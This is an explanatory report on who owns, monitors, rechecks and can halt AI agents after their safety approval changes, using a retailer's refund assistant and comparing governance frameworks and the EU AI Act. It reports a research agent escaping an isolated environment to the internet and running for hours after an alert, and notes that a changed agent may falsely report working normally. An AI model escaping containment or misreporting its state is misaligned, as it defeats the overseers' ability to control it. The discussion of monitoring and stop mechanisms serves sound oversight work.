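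The retailer can detect the most expensive failures without sampling, by having the payment software count every refund for which the order record shows no return. Under version 12, the assistant receives about four unconfirmed claims a day and pays one in 250, so such a refund should happen about once every two months, and two on the same day about once in 10,000 days. Under version 13, two should happen within hours. A random sample of 100 conversations from a day under version 13 would include at least one of the four wrong refunds only about 19% of the time. The count depends on the order record, so it would miss customers who return empty boxes. A weekly comparison of refunds with the stock on the shelves could reveal those cases.

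A serious warning sign should raise an alarm by itself. Zabolotnii (2026, *Trust Is Not a Score*) criticises systems that add up several risk scores and act only on the total. In one software company's published example, a message that was 85% likely to be a request for passwords or access keys received a combined score of 0.38, below the threshold of 0.6, because the other two risks were absent. Separate alarms can still miss violations that no detector looks for. Another company's AI model wrote 79 new test violations without seeing Zabolotnii's detectors, and the detectors missed 35 of them. After he excluded cases that the detectors were not meant to catch and two errors in the test setup, they had missed 16 of the remaining 62.

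### Rechecking an approval before each action

A recheck happens just before an action takes effect. At the retailer, the payment software would check whether the assistant's safety approval still holds and whether the decision to pay this refund still matches the order. Most recent research concerns decisions like the refund, which can become invalid within hours.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "authorization decay" for permission that becomes stale or excessive as work goes on. An expiry date only partly solves this, because the task may end or the user may change their mind before the permission expires. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) analyses 17 published security advisories in which a product did something lasting that its approval did not cover. In 12, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did more than the approval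 named, displayed or recorded. In the other five, the approval survived a later change, for example to a script or a policy. The study selected advisories that fitted its definition, so these numbers cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make approvals expire when they should. Shajari assigns a number to each state of an agent's authority. If a request's number is out of date just before the action is carried out, the software rejects the request, and the agent has to ask again under the current rules. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) makes each approval valid for one use, so that a retry after a network error cannot pay the same refund twice. The approval also lapses if the target, the amount or the surrounding circumstances change before it is used. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) warns against tying an approval only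 to the list of tools, because the approval would then remain valid after changes in how the system enforces its limits or delegates work to other agents.

Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, give an example from insurance. An agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without a senior reviewer, and it approves one of $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. Their software keeps a list of the facts and rules behind each approval. When one of them changes, the software cancels the permission to pay and makes a new decision, which here is to send the claim to a senior reviewer. Changing the value back does not restore the permission, so if the retailer's refund limit went from $50 to $500 and back, every refund still waiting would need a new decision.

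Bhadane and colleagues tested this design by replaying 42 scripted cases, 27 with failures and 15 without. Fifteen approvals became invalid after they were given. The software held back 14 of the 15 actions they covered and compensated for the other, which had gone out while its approval was still valid. A version that never rechecked approvals let all 15 actions through.

| Result of the replay | Without a recheck | With a recheck |
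|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that took effect, out of 23 that should not have | 15 | 1 |
| Actions sent to a human, out of 43 | 5 | 14 |

This is weak evidence that the design would work in practice. The researchers wrote the cases and rules themselves, used no live agent, and built the comparison version so that it could not recheck. Judging by their email addresses, two of the four work for a company in this field. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary rule check at the moment of payment might catch many of the same changes.

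The replay is more informative about the drawbacks of rechecking. The number of decisions for humans almost tripled, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that people who have to approve too often get tired and start granting blanket permission. Choosing the right facts to watch reduces this burden. In five further cases full of irrelevant events, a version that reacted to every change made 74 new decisions and cancelled five approvals needlessly, while a version that watched only the facts behind each decision did neither. But if the list of watched facts omits one that matters, an invalid approval stays in force. The recheck also cannot detect an event that nobody has logged, or stop a payment that goes through another system.

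### One alert in the middle of the night

Suppose version 13 and the $500 limit both go live on a Friday afternoon without a review. At 3 a.m. on Saturday, the assistant pays its second unconfirmed claim of the night, and the payment software sends an alert to the analyst on duty in security operations, the only team working at that hour. The analyst sees two $500 refunds to long-standing customers, both within the limit and made from an account with the right permissions. Nothing suggests a break-in. The test results showing that the approved assistant almost never paid unconfirmed claims are in the developers' files. A developer would recognise the problem within a minute, but no developer is on call at night.

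Levy and Berger describe a worse gap in the legal department of a large aerospace company, where staff had built their own agent, which had begun to handle sensitive work. When somebody asked how they would find out if it stopped working correctly and who would be alerted, no one could answer.

The retailer can narrow the gap by putting the evidence in the alert. The alert should include the two refunds, the approved failure rate, every difference between the live configuration and the baseline, and the steps the analyst may take without asking anyone. It should also go to a developer and a platform engineer on call. OpenAI similarly sends its highest-priority alerts to its safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule keeps a long argument about the cause from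 delaying the pause. A team of three developers cannot easily cover every night, so they might be on call only for alerts that involve money or personal data.

The analyst also has to judge whether this is a security incident, where somebody has gained unauthorised access or is deliberately exploiting the assistant, or a quality fault, where the assistant has become worse without an attacker. The analyst can check whether a known employee made the change, whether the refunds share an address or the same wording, and whether customer data has gone to anyone else. Here the comparison shows that a developer published version 13, which points to a quality fault. It may also become a security incident if fraudsters have told each other that the assistant now takes a customer's word.

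The analyst should first stop the suspicious refunds, whatever the cause. The next steps depend on whether the cause was a break-in or a quality fault. After a break-in, security operations should copy the logs and replace any stolen access keys before rolling the system back, because a rollback can erase evidence and leave the intruder with access. After a quality fault, a quick rollback may be enough.

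A system can keep running for hours after an alert, even when someone has acknowledged it. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that a research agent reached the internet from an isolated test environment that September. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful connection, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The retailer should therefore measure the time from the alert to the actual stop, and rehearse both the manual and automatic stop procedures.

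Alerts may also come from the model provider. OpenAI monitors some customers' requests for signs of misaligned behaviour and can block some of them. For others, it can only send an alert to an address the customer has set up, while the conversation continues. This monitoring does not cover one of its older interfaces. The platform team needs to know which of these applies to the assistant, and to make sure its own software takes no further actions after a block.

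### Who may roll back, halt and restart

Stopping the assistant should be easier than starting it again, because a mistaken stop usually costs less than a mistaken restart.

| Action | Who may take it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Send unconfirmed claims to staff | The payment software, or anyone on duty | Two unconfirmed refunds in a day |
| Roll back to the approved baseline | Anyone on duty | The old versions are still available |
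| Halt the whole assistant | Anyone on duty in the three teams | Nobody can tell how far the harm extends |
| Restart on the exact approved baseline | Owner or deputy | The recorded assumptions still hold |
| Restart on any other configuration | Owner and reviewer | The changes have passed the review they require |

A rollback has to cover everything that changed. If the analyst restores version 12 but leaves the limit at $500, the assistant runs in a combination that nobody has approved. Even after a complete rollback, refunds from version 13 may still be waiting in a queue, and the assistant's memory may still contain notes from that version that a customer's word was enough last time. The platform team should hold the queued refunds until the payment software has rechecked them, and set aside notes written since Friday afternoon. The team cannot roll back a supplier's hosted tool, so it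 has to switch the tool off if it caused the failures.

A large organisation may need a central system to reach everything it wants to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes one that tracks every workload running models on the company's research infrastructure. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, not counting the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other parts of its infrastructure fail, and if Control Room itself breaks, the models' output stops too. The system covers OpenAI's research, not its customers' applications. For the retailer, a switch in the payment software would serve the same purpose. The switch should not depend on the assistant or the release pipeline, since either may have failed.

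Who should authorise a restart depends on whose interests are at risk. In one OpenAI product, a monitor can pause a long task and alert the user, who can continue if the alarm was false. This is reasonable when users are supervising their own work. The retailer's user is a customer asking for money, so the owner should decide instead. Because unanswered chats are accumulating, the owner has a reason to hurry, so restarting with any configuration other than the approved one also needs the reviewer's agreement.

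The restart can happen in stages. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused research in which models could run code or use tools with internet access. It first restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case which research could resume. The retailer could begin by letting the assistant look up orders, then let it refund confirmed returns of up to $50.

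### When stopping the service does harm

Automatic halts are quick and work at night, but false alarms also trigger them. If the retailer halted the assistant whenever a sample of 100 conversations contained even one failure, it would lose the service on almost one normal day in five. If it waited for two failures, it would halt the assistant needlessly about once every two months.

Even a justified halt can cost more than the failure. Suppose a chat costs the retailer $3 more when staff handle it than when the assistant does. Passing all 2,000 chats to staff would cost $6,000 a day, three times the combined $2,000 loss from version 13 and the $500 limit. Sending staff only the four unconfirmed claims would prevent the same loss for $12. The retailer should automate this narrower stop and let a person decide on a full halt. But if the assistant is exposing customers' data, the software should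 halt it at once, because an exposed address cannot be made private again.

In some services, stopping the AI system can injure people. Zabolotnii's example is an agent that prepares medication orders. If the patient's medication list is out of date, the agent must not place the order, but a patient who needs the medicine cannot wait indefinitely for someone to update the list. He warns that systems which stop whenever a check fails can delay care, deny people services and compete for the few qualified reviewers. His design therefore requires a named owner for the fallback, a deadline for the human review and a check that a reviewer is available. In his scripted tests, a version that assumed a reviewer was always available made the wrong decision in two of 18 cases.

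An organisation should therefore arrange the fallback before it switches on an automatic halt. The retailer would need enough staff to take over the chats, or at least a message telling customers when someone will reply. Levy and Berger suggest matching the response to how much people rely on the agent. A failed check on an informal office helper might only notify its owner, while a failure in a system used for regular work should alert an administrator and may restrict the system's use until it is fixed. More frequent checks find problems sooner, but they cost more and produce more false alarms, and staff who receive too many may stop reading them.

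## What standards and governance frameworks assign, and to whom

The retailer had to write its own responsibility table because no published framework would have supplied the entries. Most frameworks assign duties to an organisation as a whole, or to one kind of company in a supply chain, and leave each organisation to divide the work among its teams. US federal agencies must follow the government's security controls, and bank supervisors expect banks to take supervisory guidance seriously. The other frameworks are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires them.

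### Frameworks that leave the division to the organisation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes for organisations to aim for. Version 1.0 was published in January 2023 and was still the version cited in a July 2026 survey of rules for AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The framework covers change after approval mainly in an item on monitoring plans, which should provide for user feedback, incident response, recovery and "change management" once a system is live. It gives no further detail on change management. Under another item, organisations should assign somebody to override or deactivate a system whose results no longer fit its intended use. Monitoring should include pre-trained models from outside the organisation, so it would cover the retailer's rented model.

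NIST's framework makes executive leaders responsible for decisions about AI risk and calls for every person and team to know their duties. It recommends separating the people who build or use a model from those who verify it. It does not name the owner of an approval or list the changes that reopen one. Bengio and colleagues point to its provision for an explicit go or no-go decision before deployment. The retailer's safety gate was such a decision. The retailer could also have met the framework's wording on a documented change process and a chart of duties, and still have put version 13 and the $500 limit live that Friday.

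The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) has more force because outside auditors can certify a company against it. It covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes the company uses to govern its AI systems. Senior management must assign responsibilities and authority. The company must control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. It must also repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever somebody proposes or makes a significant change. An annex also covers monitoring, repairing and updating live systems, and dividing responsibilities between the company and its suppliers.

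A lot depends on the word "significant", which each company has to interpret for itself. The developer of version 13 thought the edit was a small improvement in service. The retailer's five criteria for a full review would define the term, and an auditor could then check whether staff had followed them. A certificate is weak evidence about any one system, though, because it shows only that the company had a suitable process when the auditor visited.

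### Rules for analysing a change

The most detailed rules on change come from computer security. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that federal agencies use for their own systems and many companies also adopt. Under control CM-3, configuration change control, an organisation decides which types of change to control, reviews each proposed change of those types, approves or rejects it, and records the decision. The organisation also chooses a body, such as a change advisory board, to coordinate this work.

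Under CM-4, the control for impact analysis, NIST expects staff with security or privacy duties to work out how a change could affect security and privacy before it goes live. This assigns the task to more specific staff than the AI Risk Management Framework does. For systems of moderate or high importance, the organisation must also check after the change that the affected controls still work. Another control, CA-6, makes a senior official accountable for authorising the system before it starts operating and renewing the authorisation at set intervals. Under NIST's related guidance, the official can also withdraw it.

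These controls would probably have caught the $500 limit, since permissions are an obvious candidate for change control. They might have missed version 13. CM-3 covers only the types of change that an organisation lists, and many organisations would not think of a prompt as configuration. Even if the prompt were listed, a security analyst would compare the assistant's access rights and data flows before and after the edit and find them identical. The losses came from the assistant accepting what customers told it, which is neither a security hole nor a privacy leak. The retailer could still use both controls if it listed prompts, tool definitions and model settings and added a question about safety to the analysis.

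NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The project took this name in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The agent overlays are still proposals, and the only draft outline on the project page, which NIST (2026) circulated for a workshop in January, is for predictive AI. The overlays will focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so a future agent overlay may help more with stolen access keys than with a prompt that permits too much.

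### Singapore's framework for agents

Guidance written for agents comes closer to naming the responsible teams. Singapore launched IMDA's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). In the framework's example division of duties, senior leaders decide which uses of agents to permit, product teams build and monitor the agents, and cybersecurity staff set baseline guardrails and test them. After deploying an agent, the organisation should check that it still works as expected despite "model drift or other changes in the environment". That wording would cover the warehouse's new rule for marking orders "returned".

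If a retailer copied this division, the people who wrote version 13 would monitor its effects. They know the prompt best, but they believe the edit was harmless. The retailer avoids this in its own table by assigning security operations to monitor changes to safety instructions.

IMDA also lists four situations in which a human should approve an agent's action: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. These checkpoints cover the agent's actions, not when to re-examine the agent itself. A single $500 refund might count as high-stakes, but raising the refund limit to $500 would not reach any of the four checkpoints, because an administrator makes that decision. Singapore's financial regulator has also concentrated on the agent's actions. Under its SAFR framework, as described by Singapore Law Watch, software checks and records an agent's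 proposed actions before they take effect.

IMDA's advice on stopping an agent is mostly technical. In a case study of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, it recommends running the kill switch on separate infrastructure that the agent cannot tamper with, but the retailer still has to decide who may use it.

### Duties by type of company in the 2026 Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a May 2026 conference in Singapore. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents, by Bengio and colleagues, combines AI companies' existing practices with government recommendations. It sets out ten principles and divides the practical work under each among different kinds of company. Bengio and colleagues describe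 their findings as exploratory, not as a definitive framework.

In the companion report, an "agent developer" is whoever builds the agent, often a software company, and a "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. Both have duties under all ten principles, while cloud platforms have duties of their own under only four. Five principles are most relevant to changes made after approval.

| Principle | Agent developers | Deployers | Cloud platforms | Shared duties |
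|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limit permissions to the current task | Decide which actions need fresh authorisation | Provide isolated environments | Whoever controls the product enforces isolation |
| Traceable identity | Build the system that issues credentials | Re-attest when the agent or its model changes | Tie credentials to a trusted environment | Set a policy for agents that outlive the session that authorised them |
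| Validated deployment | Build test environments and grading methods | Set release criteria, and conditions for widening or narrowing autonomy | None listed | Coordinate tests of how several agents interact |
| Runtime assurance | Build memory checkpoints that allow a rollback | Set the thresholds for intervention | Contain each session and clear it at the end | Detect drift independently of the agent |
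| Interruptibility | Build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning | Decide when an anomaly is serious enough to intervene | None listed | Whoever controls the execution environment reverses the agent's effects |

Re-attestation is the closest the guidance comes to a trigger for a new review. Credentials establish an agent's identity and what it may do, so the deployer has to confirm them again when the agent or its underlying model changes. Model providers should help by announcing material changes, such as further training or an upgrade in capability. Bengio and colleagues also reject one-time approval of agents. They cite an AWS scheme in which systems work under mandatory human oversight and automatically lose some of their autonomy after a security event. The guidance does not classify changes, so a deployer would still have to decide whether a minor prompt edit, such as a new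 greeting, requires re-attestation.

The guidance does not place a matching duty on agent developers to announce their own changes. Suppose the retailer had bought the refund assistant from a software company, which wrote version 13 and released it overnight. The retailer would have to re-attest the agent, but the guidance would not require the software company to tell it about the change. The retailer would need a notice clause in the contract, or would have to detect the new prompt by comparing hashes, which it could do only if the software company let it read the prompt.

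Dividing duties by type of company is much less helpful if the retailer builds the assistant itself. The retailer is then both agent developer and deployer, and its platform team does some of the work of a cloud platform. Nearly all the duties in the table fall to the retailer, which has to divide them among its own staff. It could start with the table's columns, assigning the first to its in-house developers, the third to the platform team, and the decisions in the second, such as how much autonomy the assistant should have, to the head of customer service.

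Bengio and colleagues acknowledge two gaps that matter to buyers. Current practice treats tools as fixed, although their descriptions and the hosted services behind them keep changing. The companion report does not explain how to retire an agent, so it offers little help with an assistant whose owner has left the company.

### Who should run the drift detector

Under the runtime assurance principle, drift detection must run independently of the agent, because an agent that has changed may still report that it is working normally. IBM's AGENTSAFE design, for example, uses auxiliary agents to monitor the main agent as it runs. The guidance does not specify who operates such a detector, which "may be built by the developer, provided by the platform, or operated independently".

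There are good reasons for this flexibility. A small company that rents a finished agent lacks the staff and access to run a detector, while its cloud provider may already record every session. A hospital might want an outside body to do it. The methods are also young, and a rule that named one operator in 2026 could look wrong within a year or two. The companion report surveys practice, and there was no agreement for it to report.

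But building a detector, hosting it and reading its alerts are separate jobs. A software company can build one and a cloud platform can host it while each assumes that the other, or the customer, reads the alerts. Elsewhere in the same guidance, Bengio and colleagues give rules that suit many different arrangements of companies and still identify who is responsible. Whoever controls the execution environment has to reverse an agent's effects, and whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, has to keep their audit trails consistent.

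The operator also needs the right information, and each candidate lacks some of it. A cloud platform would record version 13 as an authorised edit by a known employee, and it has no copy of the 250 staged conversations. The agent developer has the test results, but the people who changed the prompt might update the detector's definition of normal behaviour at the same time, so that it treats payments on unconfirmed claims as normal. A detector that is separate from the agent can therefore still be controlled by the people who edit the agent. Only the deployer is likely to hear that the warehouse has changed its procedure.

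Leaving companies free to choose who operates the drift detector is therefore useful, but nobody has a duty to make the choice. The deployer should have this duty. It already sets the thresholds for intervention, which are useless if nobody measures anything against them, and it knows most about the agent's surroundings. It need not run the detector itself, but before launch it could write into the approval record who does, who receives the alerts and who may change the baseline. A deployer that cannot get a supplier to accept the job would at least learn this before the agent went live. NTIA concluded in 2024 that both developers and deployers should be accountable, but it left the exact allocation for others to work out, and they have not yet done so for drift detection.

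### Owners and validators in banks

For fifteen years, US bank supervisors divided responsibility more clearly. The Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7, from April 2011, covered quantitative models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will default. Developers built a model. The business unit that used it owned it, and was accountable for its use and performance and for reporting any changes. Validators, who generally had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in its passing, tested it. Control staff could restrict its use, and internal auditors checked that everyone had followed the process.

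Banks had to revalidate a model after a material change and review every model at least once a year. Validation included ongoing monitoring to check whether new products, customers or market conditions had made the model unsuitable. Supervisors also wanted banks to consider the combined risk of models that depend on each other or share assumptions. Under this arrangement, the retailer's head of customer service would be the owner and the risk function's reviewer would be the validator. A validator who had to consider combined risk would have had good reason to review version 13 and the $500 limit together. The arrangement is slow, though. A bank might take weeks to validate a credit model that it then used for years, while a developer may edit a prompt several times a week.

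On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the earlier guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's new version, SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as *Model Risk Management* (2026). *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists other documents the regulators withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The consultancy Protiviti describes the new approach as more principles-based and more closely matched to the size of the risk.

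The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI because, as American Banker quotes the regulators, such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The publication argues that bankers now have to resolve many of the questions themselves. According to Protiviti, the regulators have promised a request for information on AI models, an early step towards any new guidance. Suppose a bank's assistant uses a conventional fraud score to decide whose complaint to refund, and a language model to question the customer and make the payment. The guidance would cover the fraud score but not the language model, although the loss could arise from how the two work together.

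The regulators have a point, because methods for validating a credit score do not transfer easily to a system that writes free text and chooses its own steps. But separating roles does not depend on those methods. A bank or a retailer can give its assistant an owner, a developer and an independent validator without waiting for the regulators.

### Reviews inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories also have rules for changes after a review, but these rules concern the models they train and much larger harms than wrong refunds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. The retailer's list of assumptions serves the same purpose.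 OpenAI also treats a one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do, because better scaffolding (the software and tools around the model) may bring out more.

According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. For its most capable models, it also reviews at least every six months whether the reports need updating. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since revised, called for a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in training and in ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

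OpenAI also reviews a model again when it gains more access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, and reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards.

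| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their daily work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

Alignment here means that the model behaves as its developers intend. In internal deployment, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Even if the model itself is unchanged, tests in an isolated environment are weak evidence of how it will behave when it can read staff messages, so OpenAI tests alignment again before granting the access. By the same reasoning, the retailer's $500 limit would need a new review. Version 13 would not trigger one,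 because a new prompt for a publicly released model does not move the model to another stage.

OpenAI's plans for safety cases, structured arguments like the assurance cases Bloomfield and Rushby describe, are less settled. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI is still writing the framework for them. Because training continually changes the model, a safety case can't be tied to one exact version. It would have to set limits that the model must stay within and state when to test it again.

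Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting this framework. Any employee can propose publishing an incident, and if staff disagree about whether to publish it, the advisory group decides.

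OpenAI has begun to add outside evaluators similar to a bank's independent validators. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which serve the same purpose as the banks' rule that validators should have no stake in the result. But OpenAI's leaders still decide on safeguards, whereas a bank's control staff could restrict the use of a model.

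### The frameworks compared

A company filling in its own responsibility table can borrow from more than one framework. SP 800-53 has the clearest procedure for changes, and the 2011 bank guidance most clearly separates owners from checkers.

| Framework | Named owner | What triggers a new review | Who monitors | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Executive leadership | No specific trigger | The organisation | Whoever the organisation assigns |
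| NIST SP 800-53 | A senior authorising official | A change of a type that the organisation lists | The organisation | The authorising official, by withdrawing authorisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whoever senior management assigns | A significant change, or a planned date | The company | Whoever the company authorises |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Senior leaders and product teams, as an illustration | No list of changes, but continued testing for drift | Product teams, as an illustration | No particular role |
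| 2026 Singapore Consensus | No single owner | A change to the agent or its model | The developer, the platform or an independent operator | The deployer decides when to intervene |
| US bank guidance of 2011, since replaced | The business unit that uses the model | A material change, or a yearly review | The bank, as part of validation | Control staff, who can restrict use |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | Generative AI not covered | Generative AI not covered | Generative AI not covered | Generative AI not covered |
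| OpenAI's frameworks | Senior leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | A move to a new stage, new capabilities or riskier integrations | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff and automatic controls |

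## What the law assigns when an approved system is changed

Laws, like voluntary frameworks, mostly assign duties to companies and leave each company to divide the work. But under the European Union's AI Act, some changes require a new assessment of the system. EU product liability law can also make a company that changes a product pay for injuries that follow.

The retailer couldn't use either law to recover its lost refunds. The AI Act's rules on changes after approval cover only "high-risk" systems, and the refund assistant isn't one. The liability rules compensate injured people, not companies that lose their own money. But the laws could apply if the retailer also bought a tool that ranks job applicants and sold an oven whose built-in AI assistant suggests cooking settings. The ranking tool would be high-risk under the AI Act, and the liability rules could cover someone burned by a faulty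 oven.

### Which systems are high-risk

The Act's duties fall mainly on two kinds of company, providers and deployers, as defined in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The retailer built the refund assistant for its own use, so it is both its provider and its deployer. A system's provider under the Act is often a different company from the model provider.

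An AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body.

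The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system's intended purpose determines its classification, and human involvement does not make it any less high-risk. If several linked systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, they count as one system.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
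| Refund assistant | No | Refunds are not a listed use |
| Tool that ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is a listed use |
| General office assistant that HR staff use to compare CVs | Unsettled | Nobody has defined how close the link to recruitment must be |
| Medical device that suggests anaesthetic doses | Yes, if it needs an outside assessment | Annex I covers medical devices |
| Oven assistant that suggests settings | Probably not | Convenience is not a safety function |

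Systems outside the high-risk rules may still have other duties under the Act, such as transparency towards users.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's deadlines because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

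Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, according to the Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 111*, also mentions changes of intended purpose. If the retailer starts using the ranking tool in 2026, such a change in 2028 could therefore bring it under the high-risk rules for the first time.

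### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification. A change has to meet three conditions:

1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

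The Act's equivalent of safety approval is a conformity assessment, in which the provider has to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 43, as published by the European Commission, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer will go on using the system. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, with no outside body. A provider that edits its own prompt therefore decides, at least at first, whether the edit was a substantial modification.

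Under the second condition, if the first assessment covered several ways of wording the tool's reports, a later switch between them is not a substantial modification. Article 43 also has an express exception for systems that continue to learn after release. It covers changes that the provider determined in advance and documented, much like the FDA's predetermined change control plans. But when a developer edits a prompt, the system is not learning by itself, so the provider would have to rely on the general words "foreseen or planned". It is unclear how specific the plan must be. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which affects who has to reassess the system later.

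The Act's wording is also slightly inconsistent. Under the definition, a change must affect compliance, but Recital 128 in the European Commission's online edition refers to any change that "may affect" it. The difference matters for prompts because nobody knows the effect of an edit before testing it. Recitals explain a law and are not binding by themselves, and this one's examples, a new operating system or software architecture, offer little help with a one-line edit.

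Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which companies doing a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

### The dispute over everyday updates

In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to evaluate employees for promotion, gives it performance and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr thinks these changes together would probably count as a substantial modification.

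He finds smaller changes harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for every advertised job, or retrain it on the last 12 months of applications and find that its accuracy has shifted between demographic groups. HR staff might lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. They might not think of this as modifying the system, although it could change who gets an interview. The vendor might also replace the underlying model.

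Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples of changes that do and don't count. He suggests sorting changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, or the organisation's oversight arrangements. Changes to the surrounding system include new tools and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". Version 13 of the refund assistant's prompt would not fit that description, because the assistant could already pay refunds and the edit only removed a restriction. In a high-risk system, such an edit would fit better under safeguards, if the Commission counted a prompt instruction as a safeguard.

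Schnurr argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the regime, since a very broad definition could discourage companies from improving their systems. He suggests that the Commission consider requiring a periodic check on whether a series of small changes has added up to a substantial one. The retailer's comparison of every prompt version with the approved baseline serves the same purpose.

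Schnurr's concern about cost is reasonable, but companies cannot always tell which updates are routine. Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code, for example, looked routine and passed its tests. Companies that update often would also benefit from a narrow definition. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes Schnurr's paper, although CERRE describes its research as independent.

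Another of Schnurr's examples shows why it may not be enough to assess each system separately. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates the risk of an operation, and its vendor recalibrates it on more recent patients under a plan declared in advance. The scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But two of the other systems, one that suggests anaesthetic doses and one that monitors patients on the ward, use those scores, and their vendors tested both systems with the old scores. These two systems may now perform worse, although nobody has changed them and perhaps no single system has been substantially modified. Schnurr leaves open who should be responsible.

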